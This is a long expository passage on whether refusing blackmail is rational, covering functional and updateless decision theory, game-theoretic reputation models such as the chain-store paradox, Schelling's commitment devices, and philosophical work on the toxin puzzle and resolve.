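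Schwarz admitted that this was not much of an objection, since neither side could prove its judgment from premises the other would accept. On LessWrong, an online forum where much of this debate has taken place, a defender called dxu argued that the person reading the letter should not assume he is the real victim. He may be a hypothetical version whose response determines whether the real one is blackmailed, and if he refuses, he is very probably hypothetical. Schwarz replied that he was sure he was real and that nothing he could do would make him hypothetical. He thought he could see what dxu meant, but he found no argument that it should affect a rational choice. The defence would be stronger if blackmailers made their predictions by simulating a conscious victim, because the simulated victim could mistakenly believe he was real. A blackmailer who only reads someone's correspondence and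 asks his friends about him does not create such a victim.

Another of Schwarz's cases concerns the idea that a choice settles what everyone who follows the theory does. A man knows that having children would make him miserable. He has reason to believe his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory, and he values existing even if he is miserable. If the theory recommended not having children, his father would probably not have had him, so the theory requires him to have children and be miserable. One commenter replied that the story implies an endless line of ancestors who all reasoned this way, and that such a line could never have begun. Schwarz answered that he had not meant the son's choice to guarantee the father's, only to make it more likely, and that he could see no sense in which followers of the theory do better here.

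An updateless agent who reasons about ordinary causes avoids this result, because his decision rule has no influence on his father. So the case counts against the functional theory but not against updateless refusal. Schwarz suggested a change in this direction. Yudkowsky and Soares's agent has to assess an option it will not take by supposing that a mathematical function has an output it does not have. In ordinary mathematics, anything follows from a false supposition of that kind. Schwarz asked why the agent should not suppose instead that it is the kind of agent that takes that option, since such agents are at least possible.

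Schwarz also thought agents that resist blackmail could be built more simply. A victim so proud that he would rather ruin both himself and the blackmailer than give in will refuse even if he follows causal decision theory, and a blackmailer who can see this will leave him alone. Like MacIntosh's proposal to change the defender's preferences, this makes refusal rational for an agent with different preferences. Schwarz still advised a victim without that pride to pay.

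### The Bomb

The best-known objection comes from the philosopher William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). An agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death if it takes that box. The right box is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, ran a simulation that led her to expect the agent to choose the right box, so she put the bomb in the other one. If she had expected the agent to choose the left box, she would have put no bomb there. She left a note explaining this, and she makes only one error in a trillion trillion predictions. The agent is the last person in the universe, so its choice cannot affect anybody's later behaviour.

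By Yudkowsky and Soares's reasoning, the agent should take the left box and burn. Agents who would do so almost always find it empty and save $100, while those who would take the right box almost always pay. This is the blackmail calculation with more extreme numbers. With a price of $100 and an error rate of one in a trillion trillion, taking the left box is the better policy unless the agent considers burning to death worse than losing 10²⁶ dollars.

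MacAskill argues that the theory violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent that knows the state of the world and the result of each act should choose the act with the best result. Since the agent can see the bomb, probabilities and predictors no longer matter. A defender can answer that this principle assumes the point in dispute, which is whether the agent should judge its choice by what it knows now. On this view, the agent resembles a gambler who took an excellent bet and lost. But the gambler cannot take back his stake, while the agent in front of the boxes can still walk away for $100. The comparison works only if the agent is already bound by the policy it would have chosen, which MacAskill denies.

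The odds in the case are so extreme that a real person who saw the bomb should wonder whether the story about the predictor was true, and this may affect how people judge the case. But the objection does not depend on those odds. In the worked example, the predictor is wrong 5 per cent of the time, so one refuser in twenty still gets a letter, and Guaranteed Payoffs implies that each of them should pay.

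MacAskill also questions which kinds of prediction the theory applies to. A predictor might know only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two. She would not be running anything like the agent's algorithm, so the theory would seem to treat her prediction as a mere correlation and recommend taking both boxes. If someone gradually turned a simple physical process that happened to correlate with people's choices into a thinking predictor, the recommendation would have to switch at some point. MacAskill also doubts that there is always a fact about which algorithm something is running. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever an ordinary one shows none, and the reverse. The two calculators run different algorithms if the sign means the same thing in both places, but the same algorithm if its meaning is reversed abroad.

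A defender could accept that threats depend on the agent's decision to different degrees. If a blackmailer predicts who will pay from their nationality, one victim's decision to refuse hardly changes his chance of receiving a letter, so he should pay. If she has studied him closely, his decision may change that chance a great deal. This makes the sudden switch less arbitrary, since it comes where the two policies have equal expected value. It also means the theory recommends refusing a one-off threat in fewer real cases, because few blackmailers know their victims well enough.

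### How far back to stand

An updateless agent chooses its policy from a point before it learned certain facts, so it needs to know which facts to set aside. For ordinary blackmail, it is enough to go back to just before the blackmailer made her prediction. An agent that goes further back can still act on what it learns later, because its policy can depend on that information. For example, its policy could be to refuse unless it has learned that this blackmailer often misjudges people.

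In other cases, such as the problem known as counterfactual mugging, the starting point matters. A predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, he asks the agent for 100. If it lands heads, he gives the agent 1,000, but only if he predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth (0.5 × 1,000) − (0.5 × 100), or 450. Once the agent knows that the coin landed tails, paying just costs it 100. An agent will therefore pay if it chooses as if the coin had not yet been tossed, but not if it chooses from a point after seeing the result. A stranger version replaces the coin with a mathematical fact that the agent has not yet worked out, such as whether a distant digit of pi is odd or even. To pay in that case, the agent must give weight to an outcome that was never possible.

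A rule proposed in the comments on the forum post *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”* is that the agent should choose as if from any time before it first learned that it would face the problem. This rule works for blackmail, but it makes the answer to the coin problem depend on the order in which the agent learns things. Under this rule, someone who hears about the predictor's offer before seeing the coin should pay, but someone who sees the coin first should not, even though the offer is the same.

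An agent could instead set aside nearly everything it has learned. Another commenter pointed out that it would then no longer know how common its own values were, and might have to give weight to other values when deciding what to pursue. The post's author replied that an agent that did so fully would not even know what kind of universe it was in. If it set aside its own values but kept what physicists have taught it about the universe's size, it would be choosing selectively what to ignore.

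### A theory of commitment

The post's main proposal is that updateless choice should not be presented as a rival to causal and evidential decision theory. Everyone agrees that it would be good to precommit to refusing blackmail before a predictor forms her forecast. The post suggests making one general commitment, as early as possible, to do whatever it would have been good to have precommitted to. Decision theory would still cover which choices are rational, and "commitment theory" would cover how agents should bind their future selves to choices that might be irrational when the time came.

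This allows a person to agree with Yudkowsky and Soares about what to do while agreeing with Lewis and Parfit about how to describe it. In the post's retelling of the Bomb case, the agent wants to take the safe box and believes it would be better for him. He takes the bomb because he long ago made loyalty to his earlier self part of his character. The author thinks such a commitment is possible because people already do something similar when they resolve in the evening to get up early and then do so without wanting to. The author says it is an empirical question whether anyone could keep to it with a bomb in front of him.

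The author does not fully accept this reading and expects that a complete justification of updateless choice would have to address questions about what exists. A commenter whom the author addressed as Wei, apparently Wei Dai, objected that the reading gives up too much. He thought the aim had been to find an account of rationality under which an agent should always do what is rational, and he didn't want to abandon that aim just to make the theory's recommendations easier to accept.

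The two readings also give different advice to someone who has never thought about blackmail before the letter comes. Yudkowsky and Soares would tell her to refuse, because refusing is the best policy whether or not she ever adopted it. Under the commitment reading, she has no commitment to keep. She could now commit to refusing future blackmailers, but that cannot have influenced the one who has already written to her, so she would do better to pay him before committing.

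## The view that a commitment needs reputation or a binding device

In standard game theory, a blackmailer who takes the target to be rational will expect it to pay once the letter has arrived, whatever policy it has announced. To deter him, the target needs either a reputation that it will still want to protect at that point, or a device that penalises payment or makes it impossible.

### Credible and incredible refusals

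Suppose the blackmailer moves first and the target second. As in the worked example, the target loses 10 by paying and 100 by refusing. If the target refuses, the blackmailer always carries out the threat and loses 5 by doing so.

| What happens | Blackmailer | Target |
|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0 | 0 |
| Threat, and the target pays | 10 | −10 |
| Threat, and the target refuses | −5 | −100 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player could do better by changing only his own. This game has two. In one, the blackmailer makes the threat and the target pays. In the other, the target plans to refuse, and the blackmailer expects this and makes no threat. The target loses nothing by planning to refuse, because he never has to carry out the plan.

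Game theorists usually reject the equilibrium in which the target plans to refuse. They use backward induction, working out the last move first and then reasoning back to the start. Once a threat has come, the target does better by paying. The blackmailer can foresee this, so he makes the threat. Subgame perfection generalizes this reasoning by requiring each player's strategy to be a best reply at every point the game could reach, including points it never does reach. According to Econlib, the economist Reinhard Selten introduced the concept in 1965 to eliminate unreasonable equilibria. The plan to refuse fails this requirement and is therefore not credible. No threat comes in that equilibrium, but if one did, refusing would not be the target's best reply. A threat to retaliate fails in the same way if retaliating would only add to the defender's losses.

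This argument assumes that the blackmailer is certain the target will act in its own interest. Rosenthal (1981), in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*, doubted that people ever rely on each other so completely. He asked people to imagine a stranger who could either give them $1 million and receive $1 himself, or leave both with nothing. Even when told that the stranger was very sensible, they were willing to take a smaller guaranteed sum instead.

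In the blackmail game, though, a little doubt about whether the target will pay does not protect it. The blackmailer gains 10 if the target pays and loses 5 if it refuses, so he will make the threat if he thinks the chance of payment is above one third. Much smaller doubts can matter when the same agent faces a long series of opponents.

### The chain-store paradox

Selten illustrated the problem of a long series with a story about a chain store that has branches in twenty towns. Each town has one potential competitor. The competitors decide in turn whether to enter the market, and everyone sees what has happened so far. If a competitor enters, the store can either yield and share the market or fight a price war. Rosenthal gives the payoffs in each town as follows.

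| What happens | Competitor | Chain store |
|---|---|---|
| Competitor stays out | 1 | 5 |
| Competitor enters, store yields | 2 | 2 |
| Competitor enters, store fights | 0 | 0 |

The store earns 40 in total if every competitor enters and it always yields, and 100 if they all stay out, so fighting the first few seems a sensible investment. Trockel (1986), in *The Chain-Store Paradox Revisited*, supposes that the store fights seven competitors, earning nothing from them, and that the next nine then stay out. By the end of the sixteenth town it has earned 45, already more than it would have earned from all twenty by yielding.

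Backward induction rules this strategy out. In the twentieth town, the store has no later competitors to impress, so it will yield, and the last competitor will enter. In the nineteenth town, fighting cannot change what will happen in the twentieth, so the store will yield there too. The same argument applies to every earlier town. In the only subgame perfect equilibrium, all twenty competitors enter and the store yields to each. Milgrom and Roberts (1982) point out in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* that even if the store had fought every competitor so far, the next one would still be certain that it was about to yield.

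In *The Chain Store Paradox*, Selten accepted the theory's logic but wrote that well-informed players could not be expected to behave as it says. He said that in the store's place he would try to deter competitors, and that mathematically trained people he had talked to generally felt the same. He attributed this to limits on human rationality. He thought people make decisions at different levels, from routine to careful reasoning, and someone who has worked out the rational solution may still not act on it.

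This explains why people might fight, but it doesn't show that fighting is rational. Another response is to question the induction's assumption that the store's interests are common knowledge, meaning that every competitor knows the store does better by yielding, knows that the others know it, and so on. If the competitors are slightly unsure, they can learn something from the store's past behaviour about what it will do next.

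### How a small doubt creates a reputation

In *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, Kreps and Wilson (1982) added a small chance that the store is tough. A tough store does better by fighting than by yielding, perhaps because it enjoys a fight. Only the store knows whether it is tough, so an ordinary store, with the payoffs in the table, may fight to make later competitors think it might be tough.

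In the last town, an ordinary store yields, so only a tough store would fight the competitor there. He gains 1 by entering if the store yields and loses 1 if it fights, so he stays out if he thinks the store is more likely than not to be tough.

Suppose the competitor in the nineteenth town thinks the store is tough with probability *p*, which is below one half. An ordinary store cannot always fight him. If it did, the last competitor would learn nothing from a fight and would enter anyway, so the store would gain nothing by fighting. An ordinary store also cannot always yield. If it did, a fight would prove that the store was tough and keep the last competitor out, so an ordinary store would gain by fighting, giving up 2 now to earn an extra 3 in the last town.

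In equilibrium, an ordinary store therefore fights just often enough that a fight raises the last competitor's estimate of the chance that it is tough to exactly one half. Half of all fights must then come from tough stores, and since a tough store always fights, the overall chance of a fight is 2*p*. The nineteenth competitor stays out if 2*p* is above one half, so a chance of just over one in four that the store is tough is enough to deter him.

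The same calculation gives one in eight for the eighteenth town. Each extra town halves the chance needed.

| Towns left, including this one | Competitor stays out if the chance that the store is tough is above |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 1/8 |
| 4 | 1/16 |
| 10 | 1/1,024 |

If the competitors initially think there is a one in ten chance that the store is tough, the first seventeen stay out. If one of them entered an early town by mistake, even an ordinary store would fight. It would lose 2 by fighting, but yielding would reveal that it was ordinary and bring in all the later competitors. The eighteenth competitor does enter, because one in ten is less than one in eight, and an ordinary store then fights him with probability one third. An ordinary store can expect to earn 91 over the twenty towns, compared with 40 if everyone knew that it was ordinary. Even a one in a thousand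 chance of toughness would keep the first eleven competitors out.

The worked example at the start assumed that a single payment would turn a target known for refusing into one known for paying. In Kreps and Wilson's model, blackmailers might draw that conclusion because a stubborn target would never pay, so a single payment shows that the target is not stubborn. Refusal is also rational by the act-level standard in this model, since a target that faces many more threats still has a reputation to protect. As the series nears its end, that reputation becomes less valuable and the target becomes more likely to give in.

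Milgrom and Roberts obtained much the same pattern with a different assumption, that competitors see a small chance that the store follows a fixed rule, such as always fighting, instead of calculating its profits. Kreps and Wilson credit Milgrom with the observation that the pattern can arise even if every competitor knows that the store is ordinary, provided that they are unsure whether the others know. An early competitor may then expect the store to fight him to deter the others.

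Rosenthal instead doubted whether players will always do what is best for them. He described a game in which two players take turns to stop or continue, and backward induction implies that each should stop at the first opportunity. He assumed that a player is more likely to make the inferior choice when less depends on it. At the last turn, the player then continues with probability 0.1. This makes continuing more attractive at the turn before, when the other player continues with probability 0.22. Still earlier in the game, continuing becomes certain. Rosenthal argued that doubts could build up in a similar way in the chain-store game and keep most competitors out.

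These models give reputation a rational basis only under certain conditions. The store has to care enough about the future. With Selten's payoffs, an ordinary store will yield to the first competitor who enters if it values each town's profits at less than 40 per cent of the profits from the town before. Competitors also have to interpret a fight as a sign of toughness. Kreps and Wilson found an equilibrium in which competitors take a fight as a sign of weakness, so the store yields, but ruled out this equilibrium as implausible. A long series with no known last town would also prevent the unravelling, but Milgrom and Roberts show that an endless series has many equilibria, and competitors stay out in only some.

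Trockel thought that uncertainty was realistic in most markets but did not solve Selten's original problem, which has none. In his own version, the store chooses its response in each town before it learns whether the competitor has entered, and the competitor does not know that choice. Always planning to fight can then be part of an acceptable equilibrium. Trockel argued that this change in timing is unimportant because the store's response matters only if the competitor enters. But Selten's store decides not to fight after it has seen the competitor enter, when it can still change its mind. Trockel's version removes that opportunity, and a store that could not reconsider would already have a binding device.

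### Schelling's devices

An agent that expects only one threat cannot rely on a reputation built over a series of them. Schelling described ways such an agent can bind itself in advance by changing its options or payoffs. He compared them to the legal doctrine of the last clear chance, which concerns who was last able to prevent an accident. A successful commitment leaves that chance to the opponent. But if the binding device fails to deter the opponent, both sides usually want to undo it, so the agent needs to know how it could be undone.

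**Removing options.** An army that burns the bridges behind it cannot retreat, and an attacker who sees this knows the army will have to fight. A target of extortion can have its assets legally impounded or make itself impossible to reach. Schelling mentioned that England once severely punished people who paid off pirates raiding the coast. Such a law may seem cruel to the victims, but it could protect them if the pirates knew about it.

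Such a device may leave the agent unable to avert a disaster if the opponent does not learn of it in time. If two people bargaining by post each sign a binding final offer before the other's letter arrives, neither can accept the other's terms. The devices that seem least drastic may also be the easiest to reverse. In Schelling's example, a buyer who values a house at $20,000 bets a third party $5,000 that he will not pay more than $16,000. The seller can offer the third party a small sum to cancel the bet and threaten to sell for $16,000 if the third party refuses.

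A blackmail victim could try the same thing by promising a friend 95 if it ever pays. Paying the blackmailer 10 would then cost it 105 in total, which is worse than the 100 it would lose by refusing. But the friend gets nothing if the victim refuses, so once the letter comes, the friend would gain by accepting 20 to cancel the promise. The victim could then pay the blackmailer and lose only 30 altogether. A blackmailer who expects this deal will not be deterred. Schelling suggested betting with so many people that it would cost too much to negotiate with them all. A third party with a business reputation for never renegotiating would also be harder to buy off.

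**Delegation** means handing the decision to someone who cannot or will not give way. The agent may send a messenger with fixed instructions and no means of getting new ones, or choose a representative with different interests. Schelling's example is a motor insurer, which can threaten to go to court more convincingly than a private driver can because it has future claims to think about. This works only while the representative is independent. If the agent can still send new instructions after the threat has failed, the opponent will press for them. Schelling also noted that some negotiators are rewarded mainly for reaching an agreement, and they may want to concede sooner than the agent does.

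An agent can commit itself by staking its reputation on a position. A government can announce its position so publicly that any concession would look like appeasement, or a union can tell its members that only an incompetent negotiator would settle for less than $2. The audience must be able to see both the original position and the outcome, so a secret settlement can make the commitment ineffective. The opponent may also help the agent find an excuse for conceding. If the union has demanded a rise based on "productivity", the two sides can disagree about what the word means until nobody can tell whether the union gave in.

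Schelling therefore advised making a threat precise and attaching it to acts everyone can see. He also suggested dividing a large threat into smaller ones. A donor is unlikely to cut off all aid over one misuse of funds, but it might make a small cut each time, and the first few cuts would make the later ones easier to believe. Even then, the commitment depends on there being later occasions, because without them the agent has no reason to carry out a threat to influence future behavior.

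**Leaving something to chance.** A defender that would never deliberately start a disastrous war might still do something that could lead to one by accident. Suppose its rival has occupied territory, which is a loss of 10 for the defender and a gain of 4 for the rival. War would be a loss of 100 for each of them, so starting one over a loss of 10 would be irrational. But the defender might move its troops close enough to create a 5 per cent risk of war, which is an expected loss of 5 for each side. If the rival would rather leave than face this risk, the move is worthwhile for the defender.

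The rival may stay, however, because it values the territory more than the defender thought or expects the defender to withdraw first. The defender then has to choose between backing down and running the risk again. The device makes the threat smaller and so more believable, but does not bind the defender to continue. If both sides continue, they may end up in a war that neither would have chosen.

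### Time inconsistency in policy

Governments face the same difficulty even when they are not dealing with enemies. In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott argued that a government which always chooses the best policy for the current situation can end up worse off, by its own standards, than one that follows a fixed rule. This can happen even if the government means well and understands the economy, because people make plans based on what they expect it to do later.

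One of their examples concerns houses on a flood plain. The government would prefer that nobody build there, but if people do build, it will want to protect them. Suppose living on the plain is worth 20 to the builders, unprotected houses would suffer flood damage of 100, and a levee to prevent it would cost taxpayers 60. The government cares about the combined net benefit to builders and taxpayers.

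| What happens | Builders | Builders and taxpayers together |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds | 0 | 0 |
| People build, and the government builds a levee | 20 | −40 |
| People build, and the government does nothing | −80 | −80 |

If people believed that the government would never build a levee, they would stay away and the total would be 0. But once the houses are there, the total is −40 with a levee and −80 without one, so the government prefers to build it. The builders can foresee this, so they build the houses, and the government pays for the levee. Its announcement that it would do nothing lacked credibility for the same reason as the blackmail target's plan to refuse.

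A levee costs the government less than a flood would, and paying a blackmailer costs the target less than refusing. Both would do better if they could not make the cheaper choice. Kydland and Prescott recommended simple rules that are slow to change, for example through laws that take effect only after two years. They allowed exceptions for emergencies, but a town about to flood could easily qualify, and builders who expected an exception would still build.

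### The last threat

An agent that has no binding device and has already been threatened can still have a reason to refuse if others may learn what it does. In the worked example, paying saves the agent 90 now, but becoming known as a yielder would add 150 to its expected costs over the next fifty years. The agent should refuse if the chance that the payment becomes known is above 0.6, because the expected loss from exposure is then more than 90. If the chance is lower, it should pay and try to keep the payment secret.

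On the standard game-theoretic view, the agent should pay if this is certainly the last threat and nobody will ever learn how it responded. Under Gauthier's test, the agent would still have to refuse if its refusal policy had saved it enough in earlier years. But on the standard view, the agent keeps those savings whatever it does now, so they give it no reason to lose another 90. The fact that refusing was once the best policy gives it no reason either. Even Selten, who thought he would fight in the early towns, did not propose that the store should fight the last competitor.

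The blackmailer can work this out too, so if he knows that the agent is facing its last threat and has no binding device, he expects to be paid, however many times the agent has refused before. The agent's best chance of avoiding the threat was to arrange a device earlier or to keep him from learning that this threat would be the last.

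## Whether resolve alone can hold a commitment

A target with no reputation to protect and no device to bind it might still hope to refuse by resolve alone. It would decide in advance not to pay, and then refuse because it had decided to. Much of the debate about whether a rational agent can do this concerns a puzzle that Kavka published in 1983. The puzzle offers a reward for having an intention, and involves no enemy, victims or threat.

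### The toxin puzzle

In *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs* (1992), the philosopher Alfred Mele quotes Kavka's thought experiment at length and tries to construct someone who could win its reward. A billionaire shows a man a vial of toxin that would make him painfully ill for a day but do him no lasting harm. He offers the man $1 million if, at midnight tonight, the man intends to drink the toxin tomorrow afternoon. A brain scanner will detect whether he has the intention. If he does, the money will be in his bank account hours before the time for drinking, and he can then change his mind and still keep the money.

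The billionaire forbids the man to arrange an outside incentive, such as a contract that gives his most prized possessions to his worst enemy if he fails to drink. The man also may not hire a hypnotist or make himself forget the important facts. These rules exclude devices like those Schelling recommended, so the man has to rely on his decision alone.

The man would gladly drink the toxin to get a million dollars. But at midnight he knows that by the next afternoon he will either have the money or not, and drinking will only make him ill. Kavka concluded that he cannot form the intention, because intentions are "dispositions to act that are based on reasons to act". The man has a reason to have the intention but no reason to drink. In Kavka's view, nobody can intend to do what he has no reason to do, at least when he has substantial reasons not to do it.

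A blackmail target that faces its last threat in secret is in a similar position. It had an excellent reason to intend to refuse, but now that the threat has been made, it has no reason to refuse.

### Gauthier's answer

Gauthier held that a rational person would form the intention, collect the money and drink the toxin, for the reasons he gave in his argument about the two farmers. He denied that rationality is a handicap that prevents a person from giving certain assurances, as being a poor liar prevents someone from telling certain lies. A rational person chooses among the acts open to him according to his reasons. If choosing well by those reasons leaves him worse off than he could have been, Gauthier thought, philosophers must have misdescribed the reasons.

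Gauthier also considered the suggestion that the weight of reasons changes over time, so that the million might matter most at midnight and the illness might matter most in the afternoon. He accepted that this can happen, but a man who knows at midnight that the illness will be decisive in the afternoon also knows that he will not drink, so he cannot intend to. To win the money, he must expect that in the afternoon he will give more weight to the whole course of action, being paid and then being ill, than to the comfort of not drinking.

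Gauthier's later test for commitments gives the same answer. The man compares drinking the toxin with never having formed the intention to drink it. He is better off with a million dollars and a day's illness than with neither, so he should drink.

Kavka could reply that some rewards are out of a sensible person's reach. If the billionaire offered a million dollars for believing that the moon is made of cheese, a sensible person would fail to collect it, but nobody would infer that the belief was reasonable. Gauthier could answer that the cases differ because the man can make it true that he drinks the toxin, whereas he cannot turn the moon into cheese. The cases do differ in this way, but that shows only that he is able to drink the toxin, not that he has a reason to.

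Even if Gauthier was right about the toxin, his answer is little help to a target that has received the only threat it will ever face. Unlike the man in the puzzle, the target did not get the benefit its intention was meant to secure, so by Gauthier's test it should pay unless it can count savings from a wider policy.

### Why the intention is hard to form

Mele agrees with Kavka that ordinary people cannot win the money, but he explains it differently. He imagines a man, Fred, who plans to slip the toxin into his afternoon tea and then forget it is there. At midnight, Fred can intend to drink the toxin unintentionally the next day, while knowing that he will have no reason to do so. He wins nothing, because he has broken the rule against forgetting, but he does have an intention that is not based on a reason for the act.

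Fred's brother Ted keeps to the rules. An evil genius makes sure that Ted swallows any nonlethal liquid toxin near him, by disguising it or getting him to drink it in his sleep. Once the billionaire has produced the vial, Ted knows that he will be ill whatever he intends. He can choose only whether to drink on purpose, and since he doesn't care about that for its own sake, he can choose on the basis of the million dollars. He also never loses an intention unless he deliberately gives it up, and he would gain nothing by giving this one up. Mele argues that Ted can form the intention and win the money, although he has no reason to drink.

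According to Mele, everyone else fails to form the intention to drink because they know they will have no reason to drink and good reason not to, so they are convinced that they won't even try. Nobody can intend to do something while convinced that they won't try to do it. On this account, a target could sincerely intend to refuse if it had some other basis for expecting to refuse. Ted expects to drink because he cannot avoid the toxin, so he is like someone with a binding device. A target that is free to pay, and knows that it will do whatever then looks best, has no similar basis for expecting to refuse.

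Beddor (2019), in *The Toxin and the Dogmatist*, argues instead that it is irrational to intend to do what one knows will be irrational. The intention would be irrational even if someone managed to form it. But an irrational intention to refuse could deter a blackmailer who detected it, so Mele's obstacle is more serious for a target that only wants protection.

Small stakes may make such intentions easier to form. Mintoff (2002), in *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational?*, discusses an example from the philosopher Howard Sobel, in which a person is offered a nickel if she now intends to hand over a red pencil in five minutes. She gets the nickel for the intention, whether or not she hands over the pencil. Mintoff thinks that a rational person could win the nickel, and that handing over the pencil would then be rational despite the slight bother. He thinks the same about someone who accepts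 $30 in advance and sincerely agrees to mow a lawn for ten weeks. Kavka's claim is compatible with the pencil case, because he required substantial reasons against the act. The lawn case is harder for him to explain, unless the person also cares about keeping agreements. For the target, the reason against refusing is a loss of 90.

Sobel thought a strong-willed person could go further and make a decision irrevocable. Instead of handcuffing herself to the stove to be sure of not answering the door, she might do the same thing "all in her head". Mintoff objects that such a decision would not be an intention. Someone who intends to stay away from the door favours doing so, can reconsider if she learns something new, and makes other plans to fit. Someone in handcuffs may be struggling to reach the door, and cannot free herself even if she realises she has made a terrible mistake.

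Mintoff also considers a version based on Scott Shapiro's work, in which the person decides in the normal way, but her decision then prevents her from considering the reasons against the act or removes the inhibitions that would have stopped her. This would at least begin as a real intention, and it would also help a target, since a blackmailer who knew about it would expect a refusal. But it would work by making the target unable to change its mind, however great the harm turned out to be.

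A gentler method is to make a promise to oneself. *Resolutions and Rational Bootstrapping* (2009) raises the usual doubt, that the recipient of a promise can release the person who made it, and here they are the same person. It then suggests a forward-looking reason to keep the promise. Being able to trust one's future selves to carry out earlier resolutions is valuable, especially if more toxin puzzles may come along. Someone who drinks the toxin today would be protecting a reputation with himself. That could be a good reason to drink, and a blackmail target could have the same reason to refuse even if nobody else ever learned of the refusal. But this reason would disappear on the last occasion for resolve, just as the chain store's reason for fighting disappears in the last town.

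### Bratman's no-regret condition

The philosopher Michael Bratman defends a position between Kavka's and Gauthier's. He thinks a rational planner may stand by an intention despite temptation, but should not drink the toxin.

Bratman (1998), in *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention*, begins with why people make plans. They have limited time and attention, so they cannot work out everything afresh at each moment. They also need to predict what they will do to organise their lives and coordinate with others. Plans could not serve these purposes if people dropped them whenever their mood changed. But people who followed a plan regardless of what they came to think would have little control over their actions. Lecture notes published by MIT OpenCourseWare (2009) compare a person with such strong resolve to a machine locked into its plan.

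Bratman therefore asks how the agent will feel at "plan's end", the point after which its attitude to the act will not change. As the notes set it out, an agent meets his no-regret condition if two things are true:

1. If it kept to its intention, it would be glad at plan's end that it had.
2. If it did not keep to its intention, it would regret this at plan's end.

A dieter may badly want a dessert, but he can rationally keep to his diet because tomorrow he will be glad if he refused and sorry if he gave in. The man with the toxin can foresee at midnight that he will be sorry if he drinks it and glad if he doesn't, so he cannot form the intention to drink it.

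The condition gives different results for two blackmail targets. The first has received its last threat and can pay in secret. The second may face threats for another fifty years and knows that others will learn of any payment. As in the worked example, each can save 90 by paying now, but the second would add 150 to its expected later costs by becoming known for giving in.

| Case | If the agent keeps to its intention | If the agent abandons it |
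|---|---|---|
| Diet | Glad to have refused dessert | Sorry to have eaten it |
| Toxin | Sorry to have made himself ill | Glad to have stayed well |
| Last threat, secret payment | Sorry to have lost 100 instead of 10 | Glad to have saved 90 |
| Fifty years to come, public payment | Glad to have kept its reputation | Sorry to have lost 150 to save 90 |

The second target may need resolve. The threatened harm is immediate, while the costs of paying are spread over fifty years, and a frightened target may think only of the harm. Bratman's condition permits the target to hold firm. But the target already had sufficient reason, by the act-level standard, to refuse, so resolve only helps it act on that reason. The target facing its last threat is in the same position as the man with the toxin. So is a defender who has been attacked and would gain nothing by retaliating.

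These verdicts assume that the agent judges her past acts by their results. An agent who agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares might refuse the last threat, lose 100 and regret nothing, because she would think she had followed the best policy and been unlucky. If she had paid, she might have regretted it. Another set of notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2009) treats regret as a sign that the agent has made a substantial mistake. If that is right, we have to know whether refusing was a mistake before we can tell whether she ought to regret it. Bratman's condition explains why someone who accepts the act-level standard cannot intend to refuse the last threat, but it cannot show that she should accept that standard.

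### Which regrets matter

In *Narrative and the Stability of Intention* (2014), the philosopher Edward Hinchman accepts much of Bratman's approach but thinks Bratman has misidentified the regret that matters. He points out that any act may have unforeseen results, so an agent cannot be required to expect never to wish it had acted differently. He distinguishes disappointment with how things turned out from regret at having trusted one's earlier intention. A man who drank the toxin would hardly be disappointed, since he would have a million dollars, but he would still "feel like an idiot" for making himself ill when he no longer needed to.

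Hinchman also describes a man who is about to join a cult that will make him hate his parents. Before he joins, he plans to spend a week showing them how much he loves them. He expects to regret that week for the rest of his life, but this does not stop him from intending it, because he does not think the regret will be fair. Hinchman concludes that a plan's end has to be a point of view from which the agent could still appreciate why they acted, not simply the time after which the agent's attitude stays the same.

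The same objection applies to agents who would later approve of their acts only because they had changed themselves. Once MacIntosh's defender has come to prefer retaliation, it will be glad if it retaliated and sorry if it did not. It would therefore meet Bratman's condition as easily as the dieter does, even though retaliation would have appalled it before the change. The cult example suggests that its later approval should not settle the matter.

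In Hinchman's own account, forming an intention is like telling a story about one's acting self to a still later self. The agent must expect that later self to find the story believable. The man in the toxin puzzle cannot tell such a story about drinking the toxin when the money is already in the bank. A target of blackmail might be able to tell one about refusing. Someone who has refused blackmailers all her life may be disappointed by what she lost through her last refusal and still find that refusing made sense. Another person with the same history and the same losses might feel that she had been a fool. Hinchman's account could explain why only the first can sincerely intend to refuse, but it makes the rationality of refusing depend on how each understands her life.

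### When temptation changes the agent's judgement

The tempted agent discussed so far still knew what it would later approve of. The philosopher Richard Holton is concerned with people who lose sight of this. His *How Is Strength of Will Possible?* (2003) defines a resolution as an intention meant partly to defeat contrary inclinations the agent fears it may develop. Someone who thinks he should give up meat is weak-willed if he keeps vowing to stop and then gives in whenever someone serves a rare steak, but if he has never intended to stop, he is inconsistent rather than weak-willed.

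An agent's beliefs might explain strength of will. A smoker could resist a cigarette because he thinks he will quit for good if he does and never quit if he doesn't. A target could similarly believe that if it pays one blackmailer, it will pay them all. Holton finds this somewhat plausible but thinks it leaves out the effort involved. People who keep a resolution usually feel that they are struggling against a desire, not that a stronger desire has won. He attributes their success to a separate faculty of willpower. *Rational Capacities, Resolve, and Weakness of Will* (Cohen and Handfield, 2010) likewise treats the ability to maintain one's intentions as a distinct rational capacity.

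Effort alone is not enough to keep a commitment, because temptation can also change what people believe, and not always irrationally. A blackmail target may have judged beforehand that it should refuse. After reading the letter, it may come to think that this blackmailer is unusual, or that nobody will notice one payment. If it refuses anyway, it seems to be acting against its own judgement.

In *Rational Resolve* (2004), Holton proposed that it can be rational for an agent to keep its resolution without reconsidering what it will do or what it would be best to do, even though it would change its mind if it thought the matter through. An agent that does reconsider, concludes that it should give up its resolution, and then keeps it anyway is irrational.

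It may seem odd that so much depends on whether the agent stops to think. To avoid reopening the question, Holton's agent relies on a second intention, not to reconsider the first, but *Reconsidering Resolutions* (2016) argues that temptation can undermine this second intention just as easily. A target that badly wants to pay may also want to reconsider whether to pay.

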